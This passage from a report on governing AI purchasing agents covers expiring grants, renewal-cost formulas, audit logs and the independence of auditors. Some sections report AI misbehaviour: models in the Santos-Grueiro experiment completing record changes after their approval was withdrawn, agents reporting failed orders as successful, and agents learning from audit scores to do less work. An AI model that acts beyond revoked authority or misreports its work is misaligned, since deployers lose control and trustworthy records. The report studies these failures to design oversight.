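Permissions can also expire separately. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design in which each permission has its own time limit and only unexpired ones count. The company could end the glass permission when the laboratory opens and keep the paper permission in place. Any helper's authority over glass would end at the same time.

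### Building long authority from short grants

Some agents work for months with nobody present when a job starts. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes two levels of authority for such agents. The owner signs a standing delegation that sets the agent's identity, the widest authority it may have, its schedule and a final expiry date. The agent cannot act on this delegation directly. At the start of each working cycle, the system uses the delegation to issue a short grant for that cycle's task and attaches the owner's current rules.

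The head of purchasing could sign one standing delegation for the quarter, and the system could issue a new grant at 6 a.m. every working day. If the company adds a rule against a supplier on Monday afternoon, Tuesday's grant includes it without anyone reauthorising the agent. Each grant also records the rules in force that day, so if the finance director later asks about an order from 12 February, the head of purchasing can show which rules applied.

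Kaul and colleagues have not yet published test results. Their design also depends heavily on the standing delegation having a final expiry date. Without one, the daily grants would amount to permanent authority, because they are issued without anyone making a new decision. When the delegation expires, someone has to review how the agent used its authority, decide whether to renew it and, if so, sign again. The new record should show who decided, what they examined and what they changed.

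### How often to renew

The company can use a formula to decide how often to hold that human review. Suppose faults arise in a grant at a rate of λ a day, and each costs the company h dollars a day until a review finds it. A review costs c dollars and finds an existing fault with probability d. The company reviews the grant every T days.

A fault is equally likely to start at any moment in the T days between two reviews, so the next review comes T/2 days later on average. If every review has the same independent chance d of finding the fault, the company needs 1/d reviews on average. The reviews after the first add T(1/d − 1) days on average, so the average fault lasts T(1/d − 1/2) days.

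Multiplying this by λ and h gives the daily cost of undiscovered faults. Reviews cost c/T a day, so the total is:

Daily cost = c/T + λhT(1/d − 1/2)

A longer interval reduces the cost of reviews but lets faults last longer. Calculus gives the interval with the lowest total cost, at which the two parts are equal:

T = √(c / (λh(1/d − 1/2)))

Suppose a review costs $400, a fault arises once every 200 days on average (λ = 0.005), and each fault costs $400 a day until a review finds it. If reviews find every fault, the best interval between them is 20 days, at a total cost of $40 a day. If each review has only a one-in-five chance of finding a fault, the best interval falls to about 7 days and the total cost rises to $120 a day.

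With the weak reviewer, halving the interval again, to a little over 3 days, raises the total to $150 a day. But a perfect review held every 60 days could cost $3,600, nine times as much, and still match the weak reviewer's $120 a day. The company should therefore pay for better reviews before it schedules more of them.

The interval does not have to be exact, because choosing half or double the best value raises the total cost by only a quarter. The quarterly mandate is further off. With a perfect reviewer, it would cost about $94 a day on these figures, more than twice the minimum.

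The formula assumes that faults are rare, so that a second one seldom arises before someone finds the first. That is reasonable here, since even under the weak reviewer a fault lasts about 30 days and a new one arises only every 200 days. The formula also assumes that reviews miss faults independently, which is harder to defend, because a reviewer who never compares prices will miss an overpriced contract at every renewal, however frequent the renewals are.

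### Renewal by calendar, event or use

A fixed expiry date triggers a review even when nobody notices that anything has changed. But the date doesn't depend on when faults arise. If the provider replaces the model the day after a review, the company waits almost the whole interval before looking at the agent again.

An event can trigger an immediate review. Surapani and colleagues suggest ending authority when a task finishes or when the model, instructions or tools change, and they would require new approval if an agent that could read a calendar gained access to email or payments. Reid and colleagues recommend a fresh check at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, delay, retry or change of context. Software can do these checks, but a full human review after every event would be expensive. If the provider updated the model weekly, a $400 review each time would cost about $57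 a day. The company could instead test each new version on a saved set of past orders with known right answers and call in a person only when the results differ, provided the agent cannot edit the test.

Event triggers also depend on someone detecting the event. A provider might change a model without telling its customers, or a supplier's finances might deteriorate without anyone noticing. Expiry on a calendar date gives people a second chance to discover such changes.

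Limits on use suit agents because an agent can place a month's orders in an afternoon, long before a 20-day review. A grant that expired after 200 orders would stop the agent much sooner. Zhang and Zhang measure a grant's life in protected actions, though they note that a deployer could add a deadline. The company should add one, because an agent that seldom buys glass might otherwise keep an unused allowance for years.

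Counting use is harder when several agents share an allowance. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that track shared limits and past actions. Suppose two copies of the purchasing agent share $10,000, and a supplier's website fails just after one submits a $7,000 order. The order may or may not have gone through, so the system should count the $7,000 as spent until someone finds out. Otherwise, the other copy might spend the same money again.

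These triggers work well together. For example, the purchasing grant could end after 20 days, after $150,000 of orders, or when a model change fails the test, whichever comes first.

### When nobody renews

If the head of purchasing is on holiday on the renewal date, the agent's authority can either lapse or continue by default. If the default is to lapse, anyone who wants the agent to keep its authority has to make the case for it, whereas if the default is to continue, someone who doubts the agent has to object, and employees may put that off when the agent seems to be working.

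Forgetting to renew an agent's authority can also be costly. If the company forgets one renewal in fifty and each lapse costs $10,000 in lost production, each renewal adds an expected cost of $200. In the illustration with perfect reviews, this lengthens the best interval between renewals from 20 to about 24 days and raises the daily cost from $40 to $49. Reminders and a deputy who can sign would remove most of that added cost. Without them, a reviewer may also have to choose between signing immediately and stopping the workshop, and will probably sign without reading much.

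Whether an agent's authority should lapse by default after a missed review depends on what the agent could do with it. Permission to request quotations can continue for a few days, because a pointless quotation does little harm, but permission to buy cut steel should lapse. The agent could still draft steel orders for the head of purchasing to send when they return.

### A lapse in the middle of a task

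A grant may expire while the agent is still working. Suppose the agent reserves some steel shortly before midnight on 31 March and sends the dealer a message that will turn the reservation into an order the next morning. At midnight the company cancels the agent's credential, shuts down its process and receives confirmation that the task is cancelled. The dealer's system already has the message, so it may still place the order.

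In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) use a similar case to show why those three steps are not enough. Letting authority lapse safely also means dealing with queued messages, reservations, scheduled jobs and credentials that the agent passed to others. Every service that could still carry out an action has to refuse new actions under the old authority and account for those it accepted earlier. Their protocol reports the authority as closed, still open or unknown, and never counts a timeout as closed.

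In the tests, a late action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task, and in one that ended the authority at its source without blocking it at the receiving service. Runs that took both steps stopped the late action, even after a restart. The tests involved no outside providers, and getting their cooperation would be the hard part in practice. If the steel dealer offers no way to check or block a pending order, the company cannot confirm that the authority has fully lapsed.

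Shajari describes a way for a service to detect outdated authority. Each approved action carries the version number of the agent's authority, and the service refuses the action if that authority has since changed. The number changes only when the authority does, so renewing a mandate on identical terms need not invalidate orders already in progress.

Agents do not reliably notice such changes on their own. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave five models 18 tasks that involved making lasting changes to a service's records. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. During the task, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions, sometimes without telling the agent. The numbers below count runs in which the agent completed the change without authority.

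| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter blocked some of the runs. Agents could not have discovered some of the changes without a signal. But 14 were visible through the agents' ordinary tools, and the four models with complete results still went ahead in 8 to 13 of those cases. A status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more than it helped Sonnet. Sol used it in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet used it in 12.

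Telling the agent is therefore worthwhile, but the service also has to check the authority when it makes the change. This check necessarily stopped every unauthorised change in the experiment, and in separate timing tests it added less than a thousandth of a second on average. An agent that is refused may also find another permitted way to be useful. In a related coding test, three of the models had lost permission to publish to a live system without being told. In 11 of 12 runs, they instead published to a separate test system that their instructions named as the fallback.

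Blocking all of an agent's actions when its authority expires at midnight can also cause harm. If the agent has cancelled a steel order but not yet placed the replacement, the workshop may end up with no steel. The grant of authority should therefore specify what the agent may finish after expiry. For example, it could allow seven days to complete or cancel existing orders, with no new purchases and no spending beyond the amounts already committed.

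If an agent may keep using expired authority for work it has already begun, that permission needs its own deadline. A US surveillance power known as Section 215 expired in March 2020, but the law let the FBI keep using it in investigations that had begun earlier. An investigation can last for years, so the FBI could still be using the power long after it expired.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law or a public agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for US state agencies in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. Several later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took more time than legislators thought they were worth.

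Texas still reviews most state agencies about every 12 years, and an agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. These reviews have changed agencies' rules and duties far more often than they have closed an agency. Similarly, renewing an AI agent's authority but removing one bad permission may be more useful than only being able to renew or end all of it.

The deadline also gives power to anyone who can block the renewal. In 2017 the regular session of the Texas legislature ended without a bill to continue the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. Hardly anyone wanted the licensing to stop, but the two chambers had fought over unrelated legislation. The governor had to call a special session to keep the board open. At the furniture company, a finance director could similarly hold up the purchasing agent's renewal to win an argument about next year's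 budget. A short extension on existing terms would reduce that pressure, as long as nobody could extend the grant twice without a review.

Experience with sunset laws is better evidence about these side effects than about whether renewal improves performance. States chose whether to adopt and keep the laws, so differences between their agencies may have had other causes.

### Research-ethics review

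The Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on people in the United States, used to require an ethics board to review each continuing study at least once a year. The 2018 revision, which took general effect in January 2019, dropped this requirement for most studies that pose minimal risk and for studies that have only data analysis or the collection of routine clinical follow-up data left to do.

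Boards can still require an annual review of such a study, but they must record their reasons. Researchers must still get approval before changing a study and must report unexpected problems. For studies where regulators thought yearly paperwork added little protection, the revision therefore replaced scheduled oversight with oversight triggered by events.

The renewal formula supports the same distinction. If a fault in the purchasing agent's grant cost $4 a day instead of $400, the best renewal interval with a perfect reviewer would rise from 20 days to 200. A company that reviewed its paper-buying permission as often as its steel-buying permission would waste most of the effort it spent reviewing the paper permission.

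The rule change does not prove that research participants are equally safe without annual review. It also relies on researchers to report changes, and researchers who hide them can lose their funding or their right to do research. An AI agent faces no such penalty, so the company would have to learn of changes through software or contract terms with the provider.

### Web certificates

Web certificates are the closest large-scale parallel to renewing an agent's authority. Browsers use a certificate to check that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. If the website's address gets a new owner, the previous owner may still have a working key and could use it to impersonate the site until the certificate expires.

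*Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) found more than 9 million certificates between 2016 and 2023 that left an outsider with this kind of access. The researchers lacked the data to measure how many outsiders abused it. Cancelling such certificates gave little protection, because Chrome and Edge did not check for cancellation and other browsers often accepted a certificate when they could not complete the check.

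Ma and colleagues simulated cutting the maximum lifetime of TLS certificates from 398 days to 90. The paper's abstract reports a 75% reduction in outsiders' access to valid keys, but its introduction reports 29–67% fewer days of stale validity and 42–70% fewer stale certificates. The lead author's later slides, *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, 2024), describe the 75% as a reduction in time and report a reduction of only 1–56% in the number of certificates. The benefit looks substantial, but its size depends on the measure and on the kind of change that made the certificate stale.

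In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers set common rules, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of certificates in stages. Twenty-five issuers voted for *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also supported it. According to DigiCert, a certificate seller, the maximum fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

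The ballot's main argument also applies to agents. A certificate records facts that were true when it was issued, and they become less reliable with time. Cancellation works only if several parties act promptly, whereas a browser can enforce an expiry date without contacting anyone. An agent's mandate likewise ends on its expiry date even if nobody noticed a fault or the list of withdrawn grants failed to arrive.

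Short lifetimes make manual renewal impractical. A company with 1,000 certificates has to make about 920 renewals a year if each certificate lasts 398 days, but about 7,800 if each lasts 47 days. Automation can handle this. *No domain left behind* (2016), an early study of Let's Encrypt, which issues free 90-day certificates, found that more than 70% of website names were still renewing after a year. The rest included sites that had closed, where expiry is useful, and sites whose automation had failed, where it is harmful.

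Where automation is missing or broken, an expired certificate can take a service offline. *The Human-Machine Identity Blur* (2025) reports that 72% of organisations had a certificate-related outage in the previous year, and that the share of teams with weekly outages rose from 12% in 2022 to 45% in 2025. The new limits cannot have caused that rise, because the maximum lifetime was 398 days throughout, but they could make the problem worse for companies that still renew by hand. *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (Pogorelec, September 2026) covers a DigiCert report on the cost of failures, though DigiCert benefits when customers worry about them.

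Automated renewal also helps when an issuer withdraws certificates early. Antipov's *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (2026) reports that GoDaddy cancelled 403,643 certificates in October 2026 after an error in its documentation, and browsers stopped trusting government websites. In a notice in Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026), one affected company described a compliance problem with no security breach and said a replacement was on its way. A company that can replace certificates automatically every few weeks should find an unplanned replacement much easier.

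Automated renewal works for website certificates because each renewal checks only whether the applicant controls the website's address, a check that a dishonest shop can also pass. Software could similarly check every day that the purchasing agent's model version is unchanged, that the person who signed its mandate still works at the company and that its supplier list is current, but it could not judge whether the company still wants an agent to buy its steel.

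The company can therefore run the two kinds of renewal at different intervals. Suppose the automatic check costs $1 and finds every fault of the kinds it covers, which make up 30% of all faults in the earlier illustration. Its best interval is just under two days. With those faults removed, the best interval for a perfect human review rises from 20 days to 24, and the total cost falls from $40 to about $35 a day.

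## Records and audits after the action

Whoever decides whether to renew the purchasing agent's mandate needs to know how the agent used it. The company's order history lists suppliers, items and prices, but not why the agent bought them. An auditor may review an order months later, when there is nobody left to ask why it was placed.

### What a record has to hold

Suppose an auditor notices in June that the agent bought four tonnes of printer paper in February. To reconstruct the purchase, the auditor would need something like this:

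| Part of the record | Entry for the paper order |
|---|---|
| Grant in force | Mandate 14, with the limits that applied on 12 February |
| Request | A message from the office manager: "printer paper, 4" |
| Inputs | The stock level, two quotations and the catalogue page, which listed paper by the tonne |
| Tool call | Place an order: paper, quantity 4, $4,000 |
| Approval | None needed, because the permission was automatic |
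| Effect | The supplier's confirmation and a signed delivery note |

With all six parts, the auditor can work out that the office manager wanted four boxes and that the catalogue used the wrong unit. Someone who saw only the tool call might blame the model and replace it, but the new model could easily make the same mistake with the same catalogue.

The recorded inputs have to be copies of what the agent read at the time, since a supplier's web page may change before the audit. Evidence that an order went through should come from the supplier or the bank, because an agent can report a failed order as successful. The agent's own explanation is worth keeping as a lead for the auditor to check against the inputs.

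In Mandato, the proxy that enforces the signed mandate also records every decision. According to Racioppi, each record holds the time, the call, the exact mandates that applied, the outcome and the result of checking each rule. The proxy also logs what the tools send back. If the office manager's message reached the agent through a separate chat window, the proxy would not log it, so the company would have to save such messages itself.

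The proxy also records refusals, so auditors can find limits that are too tight. A monthly review of refusals would reveal the blocked order from the inland steel dealer, but too late to buy that steel.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

Someone who can edit the log could hide a bad purchase. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. The log uses the function like this:

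1. The software writes record 1, an order for screws, and computes its hash, h₁.
2. It writes record 2, a $9,000 timber order, joins h₁ to it and hashes the two together to get h₂.
3. It joins h₂ to record 3 and hashes them to get h₃, and continues in the same way.
4. At intervals, it sends a hash that covers all the records so far to an outside timestamping service, which signs it with the date and time.

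In symbols, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ), where H is the hash function, rᵢ is the new record and ∥ joins two texts.

Suppose someone later changes the timber order from $9,000 to $6,000. Record 2 no longer produces the stored h₂, so an auditor who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch. A more careful forger would also recompute h₂ and every hash after it, making the false log internally consistent. But the recomputed chain will not match the hash that the outside service signed, which the forger cannot change.

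Each record is protected only from the next timestamp onward. If the software sends a hash every hour and the agent places four orders a minute, up to 240 records can be changed undetected at any moment. Racioppi acknowledges this weakness and suggests shorter intervals or having a second party also sign the log, both of which cost more.

A matching chain proves that nobody has altered the records since the timestamp, but not that they were true when written or that the log is complete. If the company left the agent's payment card working on ordinary websites, the agent could buy a car without creating a record, and every hash would still match. A complete log depends on the agent being able to reach its tools only through the proxy. Racioppi plans to test this by restarting the proxy mid-run and looking for calls that reached a tool but not the log.

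An auditor can also look for missing records by comparing the log with bank statements and suppliers' invoices, which neither the agent nor its supervisor controls. An invoice with no matching record means the agent, or someone using its login, has bypassed the proxy.

The chain also has no bearing on whether a decision was sensible. The paper order would have a flawless record.

### The privacy cost

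Over a year, a log detailed enough to explain every order would also record what each employee asked for and when they were working, along with customers' addresses and confidential drawings. Every auditor who can read the log, and anyone who steals it, gets all of this information in one place.

Mandato reduces this exposure by storing a hash in place of a sensitive value. If a dispute arises over a delivery address, whoever still has the original can produce it, and the auditor can check it against the hash. The company can also delete the original without breaking the chain, because the chain covers only the hash. For short values such as phone numbers, the software should add a long random string before hashing, because a thief could otherwise hash every possible number and look for a match.

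However, a hash cannot replace a deleted original. If the company had hashed the office manager's message and deleted the text after 30 days, nobody could tell in June whether the order was for boxes or tonnes. The company therefore needs to keep originals at least until the next audit. It can then delete the personal ones and keep records of items, prices and quantities, which reveal little about anyone.

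### How many records to read

Few companies can have a person read everything, so auditors take samples. If a fault occurs in a fraction q of actions, one record chosen at random is free of it with probability 1 − q, and n records are all free of it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one faulty record is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A sample of 50 orders has a 39% chance of including a fault that affects one order in 100, but only a 5% chance of including one that affects one in 1,000. For a 95% chance of including a fault that affects a fraction q of orders, the sample needs about 3/q orders. If the reader recognises the fault in only a fraction d of the affected orders, a 95% chance of catching it requires about 3/(q × d) orders.

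| Fault frequency | Records needed if the reader spots every fault | Records needed if the reader spots one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 15,000 |

The purchasing agent places 1,000 orders a month, so 3,000 records cover a full quarter of its orders. At $5 of a reader's time per record, reading them all would cost $15,000. If the provider replaces the model every month, the company will never have 3,000 records from a single version, so one person's reading cannot rule out a rare fault in the version now running.

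A company can collect records faster if it runs several copies of the same agent. If twenty warehouses run the same version and each places 1,000 orders a month, the company collects 3,000 records in under five days.

The formula also assumes that the reader picks records from the whole period. Suppose the agent misreads a supplier's terms and spoils forty orders in a row out of the month's 1,000. About 75 orders picked at random from the whole month would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but the first 75 might include none.

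### Random and risk-based selection

An auditor can find more errors by reading the orders that look most likely to be wrong, such as those with new suppliers, unusual quantities or high prices. Suppose ten of the month's 1,000 orders are wrong, and warning signs like these pick out 100 orders that include seven of the ten. A careful auditor would find seven wrong orders in those 100, compared with an average of one in 100 orders chosen at random.

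But risk-based selection would never find the other three, because they show none of the warning signs. It also gives no estimate of how many errors remain. Someone who learned the warning signs could also avoid them, for example by keeping a dishonest supplier's invoices just under the amount that attracts attention.

The auditor could read 80 flagged orders and 20 random ones from the rest. The auditor would then find between one and two fewer errors a month among the flagged orders. The random orders would rarely include an error in any one month, but over a year the auditor would have a 55% chance of finding at least one error of a kind nobody had thought to look for. This modest benefit justifies a small random sample rather than a large one.

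Software can also read every record. A second AI model that recognises only one error in five would, on average, find two of the ten wrong orders by reading all 1,000, while a person who checked 100 random orders without missing an error would find one. But the model might miss the same kinds of error every month, as the second agent in Anthropic's shop experiment seemed to, so the random sample is best left to a person.

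### The Gujarat experiment

Auditors have their own incentives, which can affect what they report. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court created a system of environmental audits in 1996. Each polluting plant had to hire a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit market in which honest work was barely profitable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. Several reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing business because they could not profitably produce accurate reports. The regulator considered the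 reports useless and gave them little attention.

In 2009 and 2010, the researchers changed the rules for 233 plants chosen at random from a group of 473. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. They also sent a separate team to repeat the measurements after a random 20% of visits, usually within about a week. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on accuracy, with 52,500 rupees for the most accurate third and 35,000 for the least accurate. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

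Under the old rules, auditors often invented convenient numbers. They reported 73% of soot and dust readings from boiler chimneys as just below the legal limit, but repeat measurements found only 19% in that range. Under the new rules, they reported 39% just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements. The auditors had become much more honest, though some still reported false readings.

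The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, one standard measure of organic waste in water averaged around 150 milligrams per litre at plants under the new rules and 300 at the others. Average soot and dust fell from over 250 parts per million to under 200, against a limit of 150. Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost, including the repeat measurements, at about $580 a year per plant. They valued the reduction in pollution at over $7,000 per plant, but call that estimate tentative and do not claim to have proved a net benefit.

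Every plant in the reformed group got all the changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from random assignment, the source of the pay or the repeat measurements. Under each set of rules, around 30% of plants submitted no audit report, often without punishment. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that the usual arrangement, in which a firm picks and pays its own auditor, can produce nearly worthless reports.

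The same danger exists if the vendor of a purchasing agent hires a firm to certify it. The furniture company could draw an auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms, pay a fixed fee whatever the findings, and have someone else reread a fifth of the records. Rereading should work better than it did in Gujarat, because a plant's pollution can change in a week, while both readers of a timestamped log see the same evidence. Honest readers may still disagree, because judging whether a steel purchase was wise is harder than measuring soot.

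Duflo and colleagues also discuss an idea by the economist David Rahman, in which a manager secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. They thought the equivalent for factories, encouraging some plants to pollute more, might be impractical. The test is easy with records, because the company could add 20 invented faulty orders to the auditor's sample without changing the log. If the auditor reports 12 of them, the catch rate is around 60%, an estimate that doesn't rely on the auditor's opinion of their own work.

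### More checks without consequences

A separate part of the Gujarat experiment tested whether more frequent inspections alone would help. Government inspectors made extra visits to about 480 randomly chosen plants, raising the average from 1.4 visits a year to 3.1. Citations for violations more than doubled, from 0.15 per plant to 0.35. Costly penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, did not rise detectably. In the preliminary results, pollution fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

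Duflo and colleagues suggest that the regulator saved its severe penalties for the worst polluters and already knew who most of them were. If so, extra visits to randomly chosen plants would have added little. This is only weak support for concentrating audits on risky records, because the experiment did not compare random visits with targeted ones.

An earlier experiment in Indonesia had a more encouraging result. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 villages that were building roads with public money. Normally a village had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken arranged for some villages to learn before construction that auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at a public meeting. To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost.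 Guaranteeing an audit reduced the share of spending that was unaccounted for by about eight percentage points.

Some of the misconduct changed form. In the audited villages, project officials' relatives were more likely to get jobs on the roads, probably because an auditor can spot missing gravel more easily than favouritism. An audit of the purchasing agent that compared only prices might similarly shift problems to quality or delivery times.

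The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the consequences were more personal in Indonesia. A village official who stole would almost certainly have to face the neighbours, whereas a plant manager in Gujarat could receive a citation with no follow-up.

### Audits that punish careful procedures

An audit can also make purchasing worse. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024) studied public purchasing in Chile, where officials could sometimes choose between holding an auction and contracting directly with one supplier. Auctions are more transparent and attract more competition, but public bodies used them less after an audit. Fewer suppliers competed, and contracts went more often to small, local and existing suppliers.

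The study's 2022 appendix, *Distortions by Audit*, describes how the researchers isolated the effect of audits. They compared medium-risk public bodies just above and just below cutoffs in an importance score that auditors used in choosing whom to examine. Bodies on either side of a cutoff should be nearly alike apart from their chance of an audit. The results are credible for bodies near a cutoff, but may not be for the largest or smallest ones.

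The auditors' checklists appear to be the cause. An auction has more steps than a direct contract, so auditors have more to check. They ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts, and found twice as many infractions. An earlier version of *Distortion by Audit* adds that purchasing officers considered the consequences of such findings severe. Officers who wanted a clean report therefore had a reason to avoid auctions, even though they were the better procedure.

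Sampling audits can penalise careful buyers, because a purchase with more steps is more likely to contain a fault. If each step has a 2% chance of a clerical fault, a purchase with ten steps has an 18% chance of at least one, and a purchase with thirty steps has a 45% chance. A purchasing agent that gets five quotations creates more paperwork to criticise than one that reorders from the usual supplier. The head of purchasing might respond to the criticism by telling the agent to stop asking for quotations. A developer who used audit scores to train the agent could unintentionally teach it to do the same.

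The auditor can avoid this by judging the result of each purchase, such as how the price compares with the market price, and by reporting faults as a share of the steps checked. Failing to get quotations should count as a separate fault, because otherwise the easiest way for an agent to pass the audit is to do less.

### Whom an audit disciplines

In Gujarat, Indonesia and Chile, people changed their behaviour because they expected consequences. An AI agent has nothing to lose from an audit, so the threat of one has to change the behaviour of the people responsible for the agent.

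An audit can also lead to a correction without frightening anyone, but only if the finding reaches someone who can fix the cause. The head of purchasing can change the mandate, and the finance department can correct the catalogue. If the model misreads discount terms, only its developer can fix it, and the developer may not hear about the problem from one customer in the furniture business.

The furniture company can put some pressure on its vendor by tying part of the fee to an independent audit, or by reserving the right to end the contract if the error rate passes a stated level. Both terms give the vendor a reason to spend money on a better model. They also give it a reason to argue about what counts as an error, so the contract should define that. In the short run, the company's own power to restrict the agent after a bad finding matters more.

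An agent may detect a test, but when it places a real order it can't tell whether anyone will later read the record. An audit of real work is therefore harder to prepare for than an announced test, provided the company chooses which records to audit after the work is done.

The deployer's records show only how a model behaved in one company's purchasing, so they may miss a hidden fault that appears only in rare circumstances. Looking for such faults requires access to the developer's own tests, training data and monitoring. The furniture company will never get that access, but outside auditors might.

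### Auditors for the AI companies

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the US government's current term for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of oversight for the most advanced models:

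- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

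The plan originally had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committee meet by the same day. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

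Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, or choose a scope so narrow that it leaves out the serious risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. Even in Gujarat, where the rules required auditors to have science degrees and be recertified every two years, most of the readings were false.

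*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another auditor, argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. This auditor also has a stake in the matter, but Gujarat's best auditors did leave the market because they were being undercut.

### What the outside assessors can see

OpenAI has disclosed the most about its assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four organisations that would work with access to its internal systems: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The company presents this as part of keeping its commitments under the accord.

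*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, depending on the assessment, assessors can see saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to staff. It also reports that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

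Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers that it refused.

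Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls that last right, Apollo's freedom to explain the limits of its work, an essential part of the agreement. A reader who knows that the company withheld the evidence for a conclusion can at least trust the conclusion less. In Gujarat, by contrast, readers could not tell a false report from an honest one by reading it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the pilot and thinks the four organisations are good choices. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). That is reasonable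 for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a long delay would leave customers using a model that its developer knows is faulty.

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A four-month assessment may describe a model that the developer has already replaced. Desai mentions one response, a joint offering from an accountants' association and an AI certification body. It combines a conventional audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

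### Who pays and who chooses

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform. An auditor who publishes a damaging report may not get another contract, and even an assessor who takes no fee depends on the company for access. The relationship can become close. Goodfire, for example, will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

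Outside funding can reduce this dependence. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But outside funding brings its own disputes. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much research on AI risk. Even when an evaluator is independent of the company it examines, some people who need to rely on its report may not trust it.

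The six companies could copy much of the Gujarat reform without waiting for a law. They could pay fixed fees into a common fund, let someone else assign assessors at random, and have a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests. Random assignment would be the hardest part, because few organisations have the skills and the companies are reluctant to share confidential information with an unfamiliar assessor. Repeating some of the tests needs only one more qualified team with the same access, and OpenAI already has four organisations working under its pilot.

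## Narrowing, suspending and restoring authority

Suppose an audit shows that the purchasing agent overpaid for packaging three times in a month. The company has to decide how much authority to take away while it looks for the cause. If it can only leave the agent alone or shut it down, it will tend to wait too long and then restrict the agent more than the problem requires.

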